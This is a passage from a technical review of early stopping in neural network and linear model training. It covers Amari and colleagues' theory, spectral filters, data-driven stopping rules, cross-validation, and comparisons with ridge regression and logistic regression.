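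Amari and colleagues treated the last stretch of training as a straight line that ends at $\hat{w}$. The best place to stop is the point on this line nearest to $w_0$. Half the time the line comes in from the wrong side and gets closer to $w_0$ all the way to $\hat{w}$, so stopping early only does harm, as in the one-weight example with a lowered label. In the other half, the line passes $w_0$ before it reaches $\hat{w}$, and stopping at the nearest point removes whatever part of the error lies along the line. But the error has $m$ independent components and the line runs along only one direction. The part it can remove has an average squared length of just $1/t$. Since this helps half the time, the average squared distance falls from

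$$\frac{m}{t} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{m - \tfrac{1}{2}}{t}.$$

Perfect stopping is therefore worth half a weight. For a network with 100 weights, it lowers the excess risk by 0.5%.

In practice the stopping time has to come from a validation set. If this takes a share $r$ of the examples, the expected excess risk is

$$\frac{2m-1}{4(1-r)t} + \frac{1}{4rt}.$$

The first term grows with $r$ because fewer examples remain for training. The second shrinks because a larger validation set gives a more accurate stopping point. For large $m$, the sum is lowest when $r$ is about $1/\sqrt{2m}$, which is 7% for 100 weights. This small share is enough because the validation set is used to estimate only one quantity, the position along the line. Even with this split, the excess risk for 100 weights is about 14% higher than after training to the end on all the data.

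To test the theory, Amari and colleagues simulated networks with eight inputs, eight hidden units and four outputs, which makes 108 weights. They drew the labels at random from the output probabilities of a network of the same size. They ran 128 to 256 trials for each setting and measured the error on 50,000 new examples. With more than about 30 examples per weight, or some 3,200 in all, training to the end on all the data worked best, and early stopping worked best with about 7% of the data held out. With fewer examples, early stopping helped a great deal. The threshold of 30 comes from these simulations, since the theory covers only very large samples. Amari and colleagues noted that real datasets are often too small to reach it.

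### Objections to the threshold

In *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, a guide for an online discussion group, Sarle (2002) adopted 30 examples per weight as a rule of thumb for avoiding most overfitting, and suggested that 5 may be enough for noise-free data. But Sarle rejected the theory, saying that its errors "completely invalidate the results". Sarle considered the main error to be the assumption that training is equally likely to approach the minimum from any direction.

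The gain is small even without that assumption. In the coordinates used in the argument, the error in $\hat{w}$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so a straight path from any fixed direction captures, on average, the same small part of it. The assumption that the path is straight matters more. Gradient descent converges along the steep directions of the loss long before the flat ones, so a real path bends. With limited data, the weights may still be short of $\hat{w}$ in many directions when they pass $w_0$, and stopping there can remove noise in all of them. This may be why the simulations showed such large gains below the threshold.

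Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, found another gap in the theory, which requires the data to determine every weight. This is impossible when a network has more hidden units than the true rule needs, because a surplus unit can have many different weights without changing the output. Fukumizu trained networks with one input, two hidden units and one output on 100 examples. Test error showed no meaningful rise late in training when the true rule needed both hidden units, but there was strong overtraining when the true rule was zero and both units were surplus.

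Both cases had the same network and about 14 examples per weight, so that ratio cannot explain the difference. Fukumizu also proved that, for networks with linear units and surplus capacity, the error is lower at some point during training than at the end, even for very large samples. People who train deep networks rarely know how many units are needed to represent the true rule, and they usually provide far more than enough, so the assumptions of Amari and colleagues are unlikely to hold for those networks.

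### How far the record reaches

The early results fit together better than the disagreement suggests. Apart from the simulations by Amari and colleagues, all the larger experiments had far fewer than 30 examples per weight:

| Experiment | Training examples | Weights | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 64 | 80–2,560 | 0.03–0.8 |
| German speech | 26,767 | 6,000–250,000 | 0.1–4 |
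| Sunspots | about 190 | 113 | 1.7 |
| Exchange rates | 501 | about 320 | 1.6 |
| Problems of Finnoff and colleagues | 200–1,400 | up to about 520 | at most 12 |
| Problems of Caruana and colleagues | 100–1,000 | 500–100,000 | at most 2 |
| Simulations by Amari and colleagues | 2,000–20,000 | 108 | 19–185 |

Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples, so going by the threshold alone, stopping them early would bring large gains. But the threshold comes from one network design and one kind of artificial data. Amari and colleagues also trained by conjugate gradient, which Caruana and colleagues later found more prone to overfitting than gradient descent, so gradient descent might have given a lower threshold.

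Only some of the comparisons include networks trained to the end, and several report the best point on a test curve instead of the result of a stopping rule. Many of the datasets were artificial, and most of the real ones were tiny.

The networks in the table had a single hidden layer, and those in Prechelt's comparison of stopping rules had at most two. Caruana and colleagues' largest networks were as overparameterised as many modern ones, with up to 100,000 weights for at most 1,000 examples, and long training still made many of their networks worse. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger deep networks were also overparameterised, but long training did them little or no harm. Having more weights than examples therefore doesn't by itself determine whether early stopping helps. The two sets of experiments also differ in depth, architecture and data, and the early ones never varied depth.

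## How stopping acts on a linear model

The early experiments do not explain why stopping helps one network more than another. For a linear model trained with squared loss, a formula gives the expected error at every moment of training, so one can calculate how much early stopping reduces that error and what the best stopping time depends on. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) traces early stopping to applied mathematics in the 1970s, before its use in neural networks, when people solving unstable systems of equations by repeated small corrections found it better to stop before the corrections had converged.

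### Fast and slow directions

Features usually vary together. Tall people tend to have long arms, for example, so the sum of height and arm span varies a lot across people and the difference varies little. The sum and the difference are two directions of the data. Any set of features has such directions, and the training inputs' components along them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue $L_i$ is the average squared component of the training inputs along direction $i$.

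Let $w_i(t)$ be the model's weight along direction $i$ at time $t$, and $\hat w_i$ the weight that fits the training data best. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, each weight moves towards its final value at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, regardless of the other weights:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = L_i(\hat w_i - w_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i(t) = \left(1 - e^{-L_i t}\right)\hat w_i$$

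if training starts at zero. The factor $1 - e^{-L_i t}$ is the spectral filter of gradient flow. It rises from 0 to 1 and shows how much of direction $i$ the model has learned. With $L_i = 1$ it reaches 90% at $t = 2.3$, and with $L_i = 0.01$ at $t = 230$.

Gradient descent with steps of finite size behaves in nearly the same way. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, derive the filter for any sequence of learning rates $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ as $1 - \prod_k (1 - \eta_k L_i)$. They prove that, for any input distribution, stopping early helps under many common learning-rate schedules, but not under all schedules. Learning rates that shrink like $1/k^2$, for instance, have a finite sum, so the model never finishes learning the slow directions.

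### Bias, variance and the best time

Suppose the true weights are $b_i$ and each label has independent noise with variance $s^2$. With $n$ examples, the fully trained weight $\hat w_i$ differs from $b_i$ by a random error with variance $s^2/(nL_i)$. The weights of slow directions are the least reliable, because the inputs vary least along them.

If new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, the expected excess risk at time $t$ is

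$$\sum_i \left[\, L_i b_i^2\, e^{-2L_i t} \;+\; \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - e^{-L_i t}\right)^2 \right].$$

The first term is the bias, the part of the true rule that the model has yet to learn. It falls throughout training. The second is the variance, which comes from fitting noise and rises towards $s^2/n$ in every direction. Setting the derivative for a single direction to zero gives that direction's best stopping time:

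$$t_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{n L_i b_i^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the direction's signal-to-noise ratio, $\rho_i$. Stopping at $t_i$ reduces the direction's final excess risk by a fraction $1/(1+\rho_i)$, which is 1% when $\rho_i = 100$ and 99% when $\rho_i = 0.01$. So almost all the gain comes from directions in which noise outweighs signal. The gain shrinks as $n$ grows because $\rho_i$ increases with $n$, which agrees with the large-sample result of Amari and colleagues.

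These are averages over the noise, so stopping can still do harm in a particular case, as in the one-weight example with a lowered label. On average, it helps a little whenever there is any noise.

Take a model with one fast and one slow direction, where $L = (1, 0.01)$, $b = (1, 0.1)$ and $s^2/n = 0.01$:

| Time | Fast direction learned | Slow direction learned | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
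| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0001 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.1354 | 0.0040 | 0.139 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 0.0002 | 0.0098 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.00001 | 0.0140 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0 | 0.0199 | 0.020 |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.020 |

By $t = 4.6$ the model has learned nearly everything useful. Learning the signal in the slow direction removes only 0.0001 of error but adds 0.01 of variance, so further training doubles the excess risk. This rise takes about a hundred times as long as the earlier fall.

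### One stopping time for all directions

Early stopping ends training in every direction at once, although each direction has its own best stopping time. How much error this adds depends on which directions contain the signal. The next table shows the example with the same eigenvalues and noise but different true weights.

| True weights (fast, slow) | Best time for fast | Best time for slow | Excess risk with separate times | With one best time | At convergence |
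|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 1, 10 | 4.6 | 462 | 0.0198 | 0.0199 | 0.0200 |
| 0, 10 | 0 | 462 | 0.0099 | 0.0199 | 0.0200 |
| 0.1, 1.41 | 0.7 | 110 | 0.0117 | 0.0167 | 0.0200 |

In the first row, a single stopping time does as well as two, because the noisy direction is also the slow one. In the second row, both directions have a strong signal and stopping early gains almost nothing. A single stopping time does worst in the third row, where all the signal is in the slow direction, because the model fits the noise in the fast direction before it learns anything useful. Early stopping therefore relies on the true rule lying mostly in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

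In the last row, the excess risk has two minima. It falls from 0.030 to 0.025 at $t = 0.7$, rises to 0.028 as the model fits noise in the fast direction, then falls to 0.017 at $t = 110$ as it learns the slow one. A rule that stopped at the first rise would do worse than training to convergence, so short patience can fail even on a smooth curve.

*Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks* (Chauvin, 1990) predicted that the error on new data might "weave" up and down during long training, depending on the initial weights. *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks* (Baldi and Chauvin, 1991) proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, sufficiently small initial weights guarantee that this error has a single minimum, and gave bounds on when it occurs. In other cases, the error of a network with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs could have as many as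 $n$ minima, as well as long plateaus. *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning* (Wang, Venkatesh and Judd, 1993) extended the analysis to networks whose input weights stay fixed, which are linear models with nonlinear features, and found that the best stopping point comes before the training error reaches its minimum.

### Kernels

The same analysis covers kernel models, including those with infinitely many features. A kernel $K(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature lists, $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. For example, $(1 + xx')^2$ is the inner product of $(1, \sqrt{2}\,x, x^2)$ and $(1, \sqrt{2}\,x', x'^2)$, so this kernel defines a model that fits quadratic curves. The kernel $\min(x, x')$, for inputs between 0 and 1, corresponds to an infinite feature list. Its model can fit any continuous curve that starts at zero, and it fits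 smooth curves most easily.

Training such a model requires only the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by $n$, replace the $L_i$, and the filter is still $1 - e^{-L_i t}$. With infinitely many features, the eigenvalues typically shrink gradually towards zero, so there are always slower directions left to learn.

*On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) derives a stopping rule for kernel models by balancing bounds on the bias and the variance. An earlier version of the paper reports that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in some cases. This is the minimax rate for those cases, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every problem in the class. But the stopping time depends on how smooth the true function is, which people rarely know.

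### A stopping time calculated from the data

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, found a rule for kernel models that reaches the minimax rate without a validation set. It uses a bound on the bias that holds for every direction. Whatever the eigenvalue, $L_i e^{-2L_i t}$ is at most $1/(2et)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. If the squares of the true weights add up to at most 1, the total bias is then at most $1/(2et)$ as well. The variance is roughly $s^2/n$ times the number of directions learned so far. Their rule continues training with small steps for as long as

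$$\frac{s^2}{n}\sum_i \min(1, L_i t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4e^2 t},$$

where $t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. The left side estimates the variance and the right side is proportional to the bound on the bias.

In the worked example, where the squared true weights sum to about 1, this condition fails at $t \approx 3.3$. The excess risk there is 0.0108, 8% above its minimum and about half its value at convergence.

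The rule also predicts how the best time should change with the data. For the kernel $\min(x, x')$, the $k$-th eigenvalue shrinks like $1/k^2$, so by time $t$ the model has learned about $\sqrt{t}$ directions. The variance is then about $\sqrt{t}\,s^2/n$ and the bias about $1/t$. They balance when

$$t \propto \left(\frac{n}{s^2}\right)^{2/3},$$

and the error is then proportional to $(s^2/n)^{2/3}$. With eight times as much data, one should train four times as long and can expect a quarter of the error. Doubling the noise variance shortens the best time by 37%.

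This affects the practice of finding a number of epochs with a validation set, then retraining on all the data for that many epochs. If both runs use full-batch steps of the same size, the second should last longer. With half the data held out, the stopping time found is only 63% of the right one for the full set, and with a fifth held out it is 86%.

The rule requires the kernel's eigenvalues, which are computed from the training inputs, and an estimate of the noise variance. It also assumes that the true function belongs to the class that the kernel defines and is not too large. Raskutti and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the rule works when this assumption fails.

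They tested their stopping rule by fitting a V-shaped function with 10 to 300 noisy examples, using 10,000 random draws of the noise for each sample size. With more than 50 examples, the rule had a lower average error than holding out half the data and stopping when the error on that half first rose. It also beat a rule based on a standard formula for estimating the error from the training data. The test conditions favoured their rule, because the true function belonged to the kernel's class and half the data is far more than most people would hold out.

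Later results relax some of the requirements. Chang and Lin (2020), in *Adaptive Stopping Rule for Kernel-based Gradient Descent Algorithms*, proved optimal rates for another rule that uses only the data. The rule estimates how many directions matter at each stage. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, gave guarantees for other losses, including the one used in logistic regression. Their bounds are less precise than the exact formula for squared loss, and they require a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex.

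### Which kinds of validation find the right time

Most people choose the stopping time by validation, and theorists have worked out how reliable this is for linear models. Gradient flow moves the weights against the gradient of the training error, so the validation error stops falling where the gradients of the two errors are perpendicular. Dodier showed that for a given training set and validation set, all such points usually lie on an ellipsoid in the space of weights. The most probable stopping point along a training path is the same for any size of validation set, and it is also the best one. With a smaller validation set, the stopping points scatter more widely around it.

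The stopping point can vary widely with the choice of validation set. In a simulation with one training set of 20 examples, Dodier drew 1,000 validation sets of 20 examples each. The validation error rose from the start for 288 of them and never rose for 11. The other 701 gave a stopping point partway through training.

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data by letting every example serve for both training and validation. The leave-one-out form trains the model $n$ times, omitting a different example each time, and averages the errors on the omitted examples. Generalised cross-validation is a shortcut that needs only one run. It divides the training error by

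$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-L_i t}\right)\right)^2$$

to correct for the number of directions that the model has learned.

Generalised cross-validation estimates a model's error on new data by dividing its training error by a divisor that depends on the model's flexibility. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, proved that for gradient descent this estimate fails to approach the true error at almost every time during training, however large the dataset, even when the true rule is linear and the features are independent. The failure is worst when there are more features than examples. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the estimate was far from the true error. As training continues in such a model, the training error and the divisor both approach zero, and the estimate grows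 without limit while the true error stays finite. This is surprising because the method works for ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

Leave-one-out cross-validation finds the right time to stop. Patil and colleagues proved that, as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion, its estimate approaches the true error simultaneously at every step of the run. The error at the step it selects therefore approaches the lowest in the run. This holds even when the true rule is not linear. They also note that a single split, or cross-validation with only five or ten folds, can be badly biased when features are about as numerous as examples, because each model trains on noticeably fewer examples than the final one.

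Leave-one-out cross-validation requires 3,000 training runs for 3,000 examples. Patil and colleagues found an exact formula that avoids the repeated runs, but it works only for linear models and still takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ examples. Deep networks take too much computation to train that many times, so people have to use a single validation split instead of this more reliable method.

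### Why overtraining peaks when weights equal examples

The worked example assumed that new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, which is not true when there are few training examples. The training inputs may happen to vary very little along some direction, even though new inputs vary along it as much as along any other. The weight for that direction is then very unreliable, and all of its error affects new predictions.

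Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, analysed this case for a linear model with many weights and independent inputs. Averaged over directions, the excess risk is

$$(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2)\,e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the direction's eigenvalue in the training set, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the true weights, $\sigma_0^2$ that of the initial weights and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ that of the label noise. The noise term now ends at $\sigma_\epsilon^2/\lambda$, so directions with small eigenvalues do the most damage. They are also the slowest to learn, which is why stopping works well here.

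The number of small eigenvalues depends on the number of examples per weight. With two examples per weight, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.17. With one, the eigenvalues extend down to zero. With half an example per weight, half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about 0.09. Gradient descent never moves the weights along the directions with a zero eigenvalue, which Advani and colleagues call a frozen subspace, so these directions cause no overtraining.

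The next table follows from their formulas, with initial weights of zero, a weight variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.2. The test error includes the noise in the new labels. The last column gives the lowest average error that any method can achieve in this setting. In their calculations, the error from stopping at the best time was within 3% of this minimum.

| Examples per weight | Test error after unlimited training | Lowest achievable |
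|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Stopping is essential when weights and examples are about equal in number, and nearly useless when either far outnumbers the other. The results of Amari and colleagues cover the case where examples are plentiful. When the numbers are about equal, making the model either smaller or larger can prevent overtraining. A rule of thumb that sets only a minimum number of examples per weight leaves out the option of a larger model.

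The harm from overtraining grows roughly in proportion to the variance of the noise, but the best stopping time grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. When there is little noise, the best stopping time is longest when there is about one training example per weight, because even the directions the model learns slowly contain information worth learning.

Training never changes the weights along frozen directions, those in which the training data do not vary, so the model keeps its initial weights there. With half as many examples as weights, the error from these directions is 0.5 on the scale of the table if the initial weights are zero, and 1.0 if they are as large as the true weights. Large initial weights also harm early stopping when there are about as many examples as weights, because training has to end before their influence has faded. When there are more examples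 than weights and little noise, the fully trained model does not depend on its initial weights.

Advani and colleagues also analysed networks with several linear layers and a single output. If the initial weights are small, one number that changes during training scales the learning speed in every direction. This adds a plateau at the start of training, but the model still learns directions with large eigenvalues first, so early stopping should help about as much as it does with one layer.

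### From linear models to small nonlinear networks

Dodier warned against extending the linear theory directly to nonlinear networks. With enough data, a nonlinear model behaves like a linear one close to its final weights, but early stopping depends on the whole path from the initial weights, where this approximation may not hold.

Advani and colleagues tested the extension by simulation. They used a network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units to generate 300 training labels, with as much noise as signal. On these data they trained networks with up to 16,326 hidden units, adjusting only the second layer and leaving the first at its random initial weights. Overtraining was worst at about 300 hidden units, where the number of trained weights equals the number of examples. The largest network did best when training stopped at the best time, but a network with about 60 hidden units did best after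 very long training.

This agrees closely with the linear theory, but it barely tests whether the theory carries over to deep networks, because a network with a fixed first layer is itself a linear model. It tests only the theory's assumptions about how the features are distributed.

The same experiments help to explain why Finnoff and colleagues had earlier found that stopping helped even on problems without noise. Advani and colleagues showed that any part of the true rule that a model cannot represent acts much like label noise during training, so a model whose features are too limited can overtrain even on clean labels.

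Training both layers is a better test because the features can change. Overtraining again peaked where the total number of weights equalled the number of examples, at about 19 hidden units. With the best stopping time, a network with 34,430 hidden units did very well, while without early stopping the best network had only about five. During long training, the test error at the peak seemed to level off, whereas in the linear model it kept growing.

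Advani and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten sevens from nines in 1,024 images. The pattern was similar but weaker, partly because these networks were trained for only 5,000 epochs, compared with at least 75,000 in the other simulations. The largest network did best even without early stopping, although stopping still improved it.

The label noise probably explains much of the difference between the digits and the artificial data. In further simulations with a fixed first layer and ten times as much signal as noise, the benefit of stopping almost disappeared for the largest networks. With very noisy labels, small networks did better than large ones after long training. Advani and colleagues suggest that successful deep networks usually have more weights than examples and little label noise. If so, linear theory predicts that stopping should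 matter little for them, even without considering how their features change.

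## Stopping compared with a penalty on the weights

A penalty on large weights also keeps a linear model from fitting noise in the directions it learns slowly, and people often treat early stopping as a way to get the same effect with less computation. Theorists have compared the two methods in detail for linear models. An old argument extends the comparison to neural networks by treating the loss as quadratic near a minimum.

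### Two spectral filters

Ridge regression minimises the squared loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - w\cdot x_j)^2 + \frac{p}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The number $p$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the pull of the data and the pull of the penalty balance in every direction, so $L_i(\hat w_i - w_i) = p\,w_i$. Solving for the weight gives

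$$w_i = \frac{L_i}{L_i + p}\,\hat w_i.$$

The spectral filter is therefore $L/(L+p)$ for ridge regression and $1 - e^{-Lt}$ for stopping at time $t$. In very slow directions, where $L$ is small, these are close to $L/p$ and $Lt$, so setting $t = 1/p$ makes them nearly equal there. The table compares the two methods at $p = 0.1$ and $t = 10$.

| Eigenvalue | Learned by ridge | Learned by stopping | Penalty that would match stopping |
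|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.995% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63% | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 0.095 |

The last column is $L/(e^{Lt} - 1)$, the penalty that ridge regression would need in that direction to give the same fit as stopping. Stopping acts like ridge regression with a separate penalty for each direction, close to $1/t$ in slow directions and almost zero in fast ones. Sonthalia and colleagues proved that such a set of penalties exists for almost any schedule of learning rates.

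### Why stopping is at most 1.69 times worse

At $t = 1/p$, stopping leaves a fraction $e^{-x}$ of each direction unlearned, and ridge leaves $1/(1+x)$. Since $e^{-x}$ is never larger than $1/(1+x)$, the bias of stopping is never larger than that of ridge. Stopping learns at most 1.30 times as much of any direction as ridge does. Variance depends on the square of that amount, so the variance of stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. Its total excess risk is therefore also at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

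Ali and colleagues proved this bound for any true rule and any features, provided that new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs. For other new inputs, their proof assumes that the true weights are random, uncorrelated and equally large on average in every direction. Under the same assumption, they found that stopping at the best time gives between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge with the best penalty.

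The actual differences can be much smaller. In a numerical example with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the error with early stopping was at most 1.22 times that of the matching ridge model at any point in training. With the best stopping time and the best penalty, the errors differed by only 0.4%.

### Which signals favour which method

In a single direction with true weight $b_i$, the penalty that minimises the excess risk is

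$$p_i = \frac{s^2}{n\,b_i^2}.$$

The best penalty for a direction does not depend on its eigenvalue, but the best stopping time does. If the true weights are equally large in all directions, one penalty is therefore best for all of them, but no single stopping time is. If the signal is mostly in the fast directions, which have large eigenvalues, a weak penalty lets in noise from the slow directions and a strong one shrinks useful weights in the fast ones.

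The next table shows this for the earlier example, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and $s^2/n = 0.01$.

| True weights (fast, slow) | Excess risk, best stopping time | Excess risk, best single penalty | Excess risk, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0110 | 0.0100 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0150 | 0.0149 | 0.0149 |
| 0.1, 1.41 | 0.0167 | 0.0166 | 0.0117 |

Stopping does 9% better than ridge in the first row, where the fast direction has most of the signal. Ridge does better in the second row, where the true weights are equal, but by less than 1%. In the third row, the fast direction contains as much noise as signal, and both methods do badly because they learn that direction before the slow one.

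*Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) proves that the second row is typical of evenly spread signals. On average over such signals, the best ridge model does better than gradient descent at any stopping time, except in trivial cases such as data whose nonzero eigenvalues are all equal.

They also studied gradient descent on the penalised loss. If the penalty is at least as strong as the best one, the expected error falls at every step, so stopping early can only raise it. Variance still rises during training, but the bias falls faster. Sonthalia and colleagues found the same threshold independently. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with artificial labels, stopping early helped under most learning-rate schedules when there was no penalty or half the best one. With 1.5 times the best penalty, the error fell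 throughout training. A penalty may therefore be why a model's test error does not rise late in training, even if the same model would overfit without one.

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that combining a weaker penalty with early stopping might do better than the best penalty alone. Stark and Steinberger show that, on average, it does not when the learning rate is constant and the true weights favour no particular direction. The combination can still do better for an individual set of true weights, and their results no longer hold if, for example, the true weights point along the direction in which the inputs vary most.

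### When stopping is better by more than a constant

In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) found that stopping has a large advantage over ridge regression when the signal is concentrated in the fast directions. Suppose that the $k$-th eigenvalue is $1/k^2$ and that the signal in the $k$-th direction, $L_k b_k^2$, shrinks slightly faster than $1/k^9$. With $n$ examples, the worst-case excess risk of stopping is then proportional to $n^{-8/9}$, the minimax rate. The worst-case excess risk of ridge shrinks no faster than $n^{-4/5}$, even with the best penalty. With 100 times as much data, the error therefore falls by a factor of about 60 with stopping but at most about 40 with ridge, so the relative advantage of stopping grows with $n$.

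This difference comes from the filters. For $L = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, ridge leaves about 1% of the direction unlearned, while stopping at $t = 100$ leaves a fraction $e^{-100}$. Ridge therefore needs a very weak penalty to learn a strong signal accurately, and a penalty that weak also lets the model fit noise in the slow directions.

Wu and colleagues also proved that stopping is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor. Their proof covers new inputs and signals that are not evenly spread, a case Ali and colleagues had left open. It assumes that the true rule is linear and that the inputs' components along different directions are independent and rarely extreme. The constant depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise, and can be larger than 1.69.

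These results may seem to contradict Stark and Steinberger's, but they concern different signals and different meanings of "better":

| Work | Signal | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Evenly spread | Average error at the best settings | Stopping has 1 to 1.22 times the error of ridge |
| Stark and Steinberger | Evenly spread | Average error, without any tolerance | Ridge is better except in trivial cases |
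| Wu and colleagues | Any linear rule, with limited signal strength | Error up to a constant factor | Stopping is never much worse and sometimes far better |

With an evenly spread signal, ridge can beat early stopping every time by a fraction of a percent. Wu and colleagues count that as a tie, because their comparison ignores constant factors. The large differences they find occur only for signals that Stark and Steinberger exclude.

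### One pass through the data

Stopping has no such guarantee against one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for only one step and limits overfitting through the size of its steps. But the one-pass method can do much worse than stopped gradient descent when much of the signal lies in slow directions, which it can't learn in a single pass.

The one-pass method can also do much better than gradient descent. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with one useful direction, with eigenvalue $n^{-0.9}$, and at least $n^2$ useless directions, each with a tiny eigenvalue. Ignoring constants, gradient descent has an excess risk of at least $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time, while the one-pass method has an excess risk of about $(\ln n)/n$. When $n$ is a million examples, these are about 0.06 and 0.00001.

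The difference appears even when the labels contain no noise. Gradient descent uses the useless directions to memorise the training examples, so the training error disappears before the model has fully learned the useful direction. The one-pass method continues to improve because its error on fresh examples still reflects what the model has not learned. When the eigenvalues shrink quickly and smoothly, as in the $1/k^2$ case, gradient descent with the best stopping time is never worse than the one-pass method by more than a constant factor.

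Most people train deep networks with small batches over many epochs, which lies between these two methods. Wu and colleagues note that, for linear regression, such training does at least as well as either method if the step sizes and number of epochs are well chosen. They leave open whether it can do better than both.

### Classification with noisy labels

Squared loss for a linear model reaches its minimum at finite weights, but cross-entropy often does not. In logistic regression, a linear model gives each input a score $u$, and the predicted probability of one of the two classes is $1/(1+e^{-u})$. When there are at least as many independent features as training examples, some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every score, which lowers the training loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges to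 the one with the largest margin, meaning that the boundary between the classes is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied what this does when the labels are noisy. They assumed the inputs follow a normal distribution and a logistic model generates the labels, with enough randomness that even the best classifier makes mistakes. As training continues, the scores of misclassified new inputs grow without limit, and so does the expected loss. The predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount.

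With the best stopping time, the expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of training examples grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, so the model is calibrated in the limit. This holds for every problem of the kind studied, but the stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, so the proof does not supply a practical rule.

Growing scores do not change which class the model predicts, so the classification error needs a separate argument. Wu and colleagues considered problems in which only a few directions matter and the total number is a large constant times $n \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. In these problems, every model that classifies all the training examples correctly has a classification error at least about $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ above the lowest possible. Halving this lower limit requires raising $n$ to the fourth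 power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, if the true weights have a finite total size, their results imply that the excess error shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/4}$, so about 16 times as much data is enough to halve this upper limit.

In their simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the loss and the classification error on new data fell and then rose. In the long CIFAR-10 run described earlier, only the loss rose, while the classification error improved. CIFAR-10 has far less label noise than the theory assumes, and the network is not linear. Even for linear classifiers, other researchers have found conditions under which fitting every noisy label does little harm, so the lower limit does not apply to all overparameterised problems.

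### What carries over to other convex losses

Logistic regression has no simple spectral filter, but its stopped and penalised weights can still be compared. For any smooth convex loss, Wu and colleagues started gradient descent at zero, used small steps and again set $p = 1/t$. They proved that, at every stopping time, the stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as large as the penalised weights, and the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees. These bounds are loose, but they can't be made much tighter without further assumptions, because the two methods can end at different minima.

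Paik and colleagues derived a related bound on the training objective. With $p$ again equal to $1/t$, the stopped weights $w_t$ satisfy $L(w_t) + \frac{p}{4}\|w_t\|^2 \le \min_w \left[L(w) + p\|w\|^2\right]$, where $L$ is the loss and $\|w\|$ is the size of the weights. Stopped descent therefore keeps both the loss and the weights fairly small.

Neither bound implies that the two methods have similar test errors. For logistic regression on data that a linear model can classify perfectly, the stopped and penalised weights approach the same direction, but the distance between them may shrink to zero or grow without limit. Wu and colleagues gave a dataset of only two training examples for which the distance grows without limit.

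### The quadratic approximation around a minimum

The argument for extending the comparison to neural networks goes back to Bishop in 1995. It also appears in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the training loss $J$. The slope of the loss is zero there, so for nearby weights

$$J(w) \approx J(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\,(w - w^*),$$

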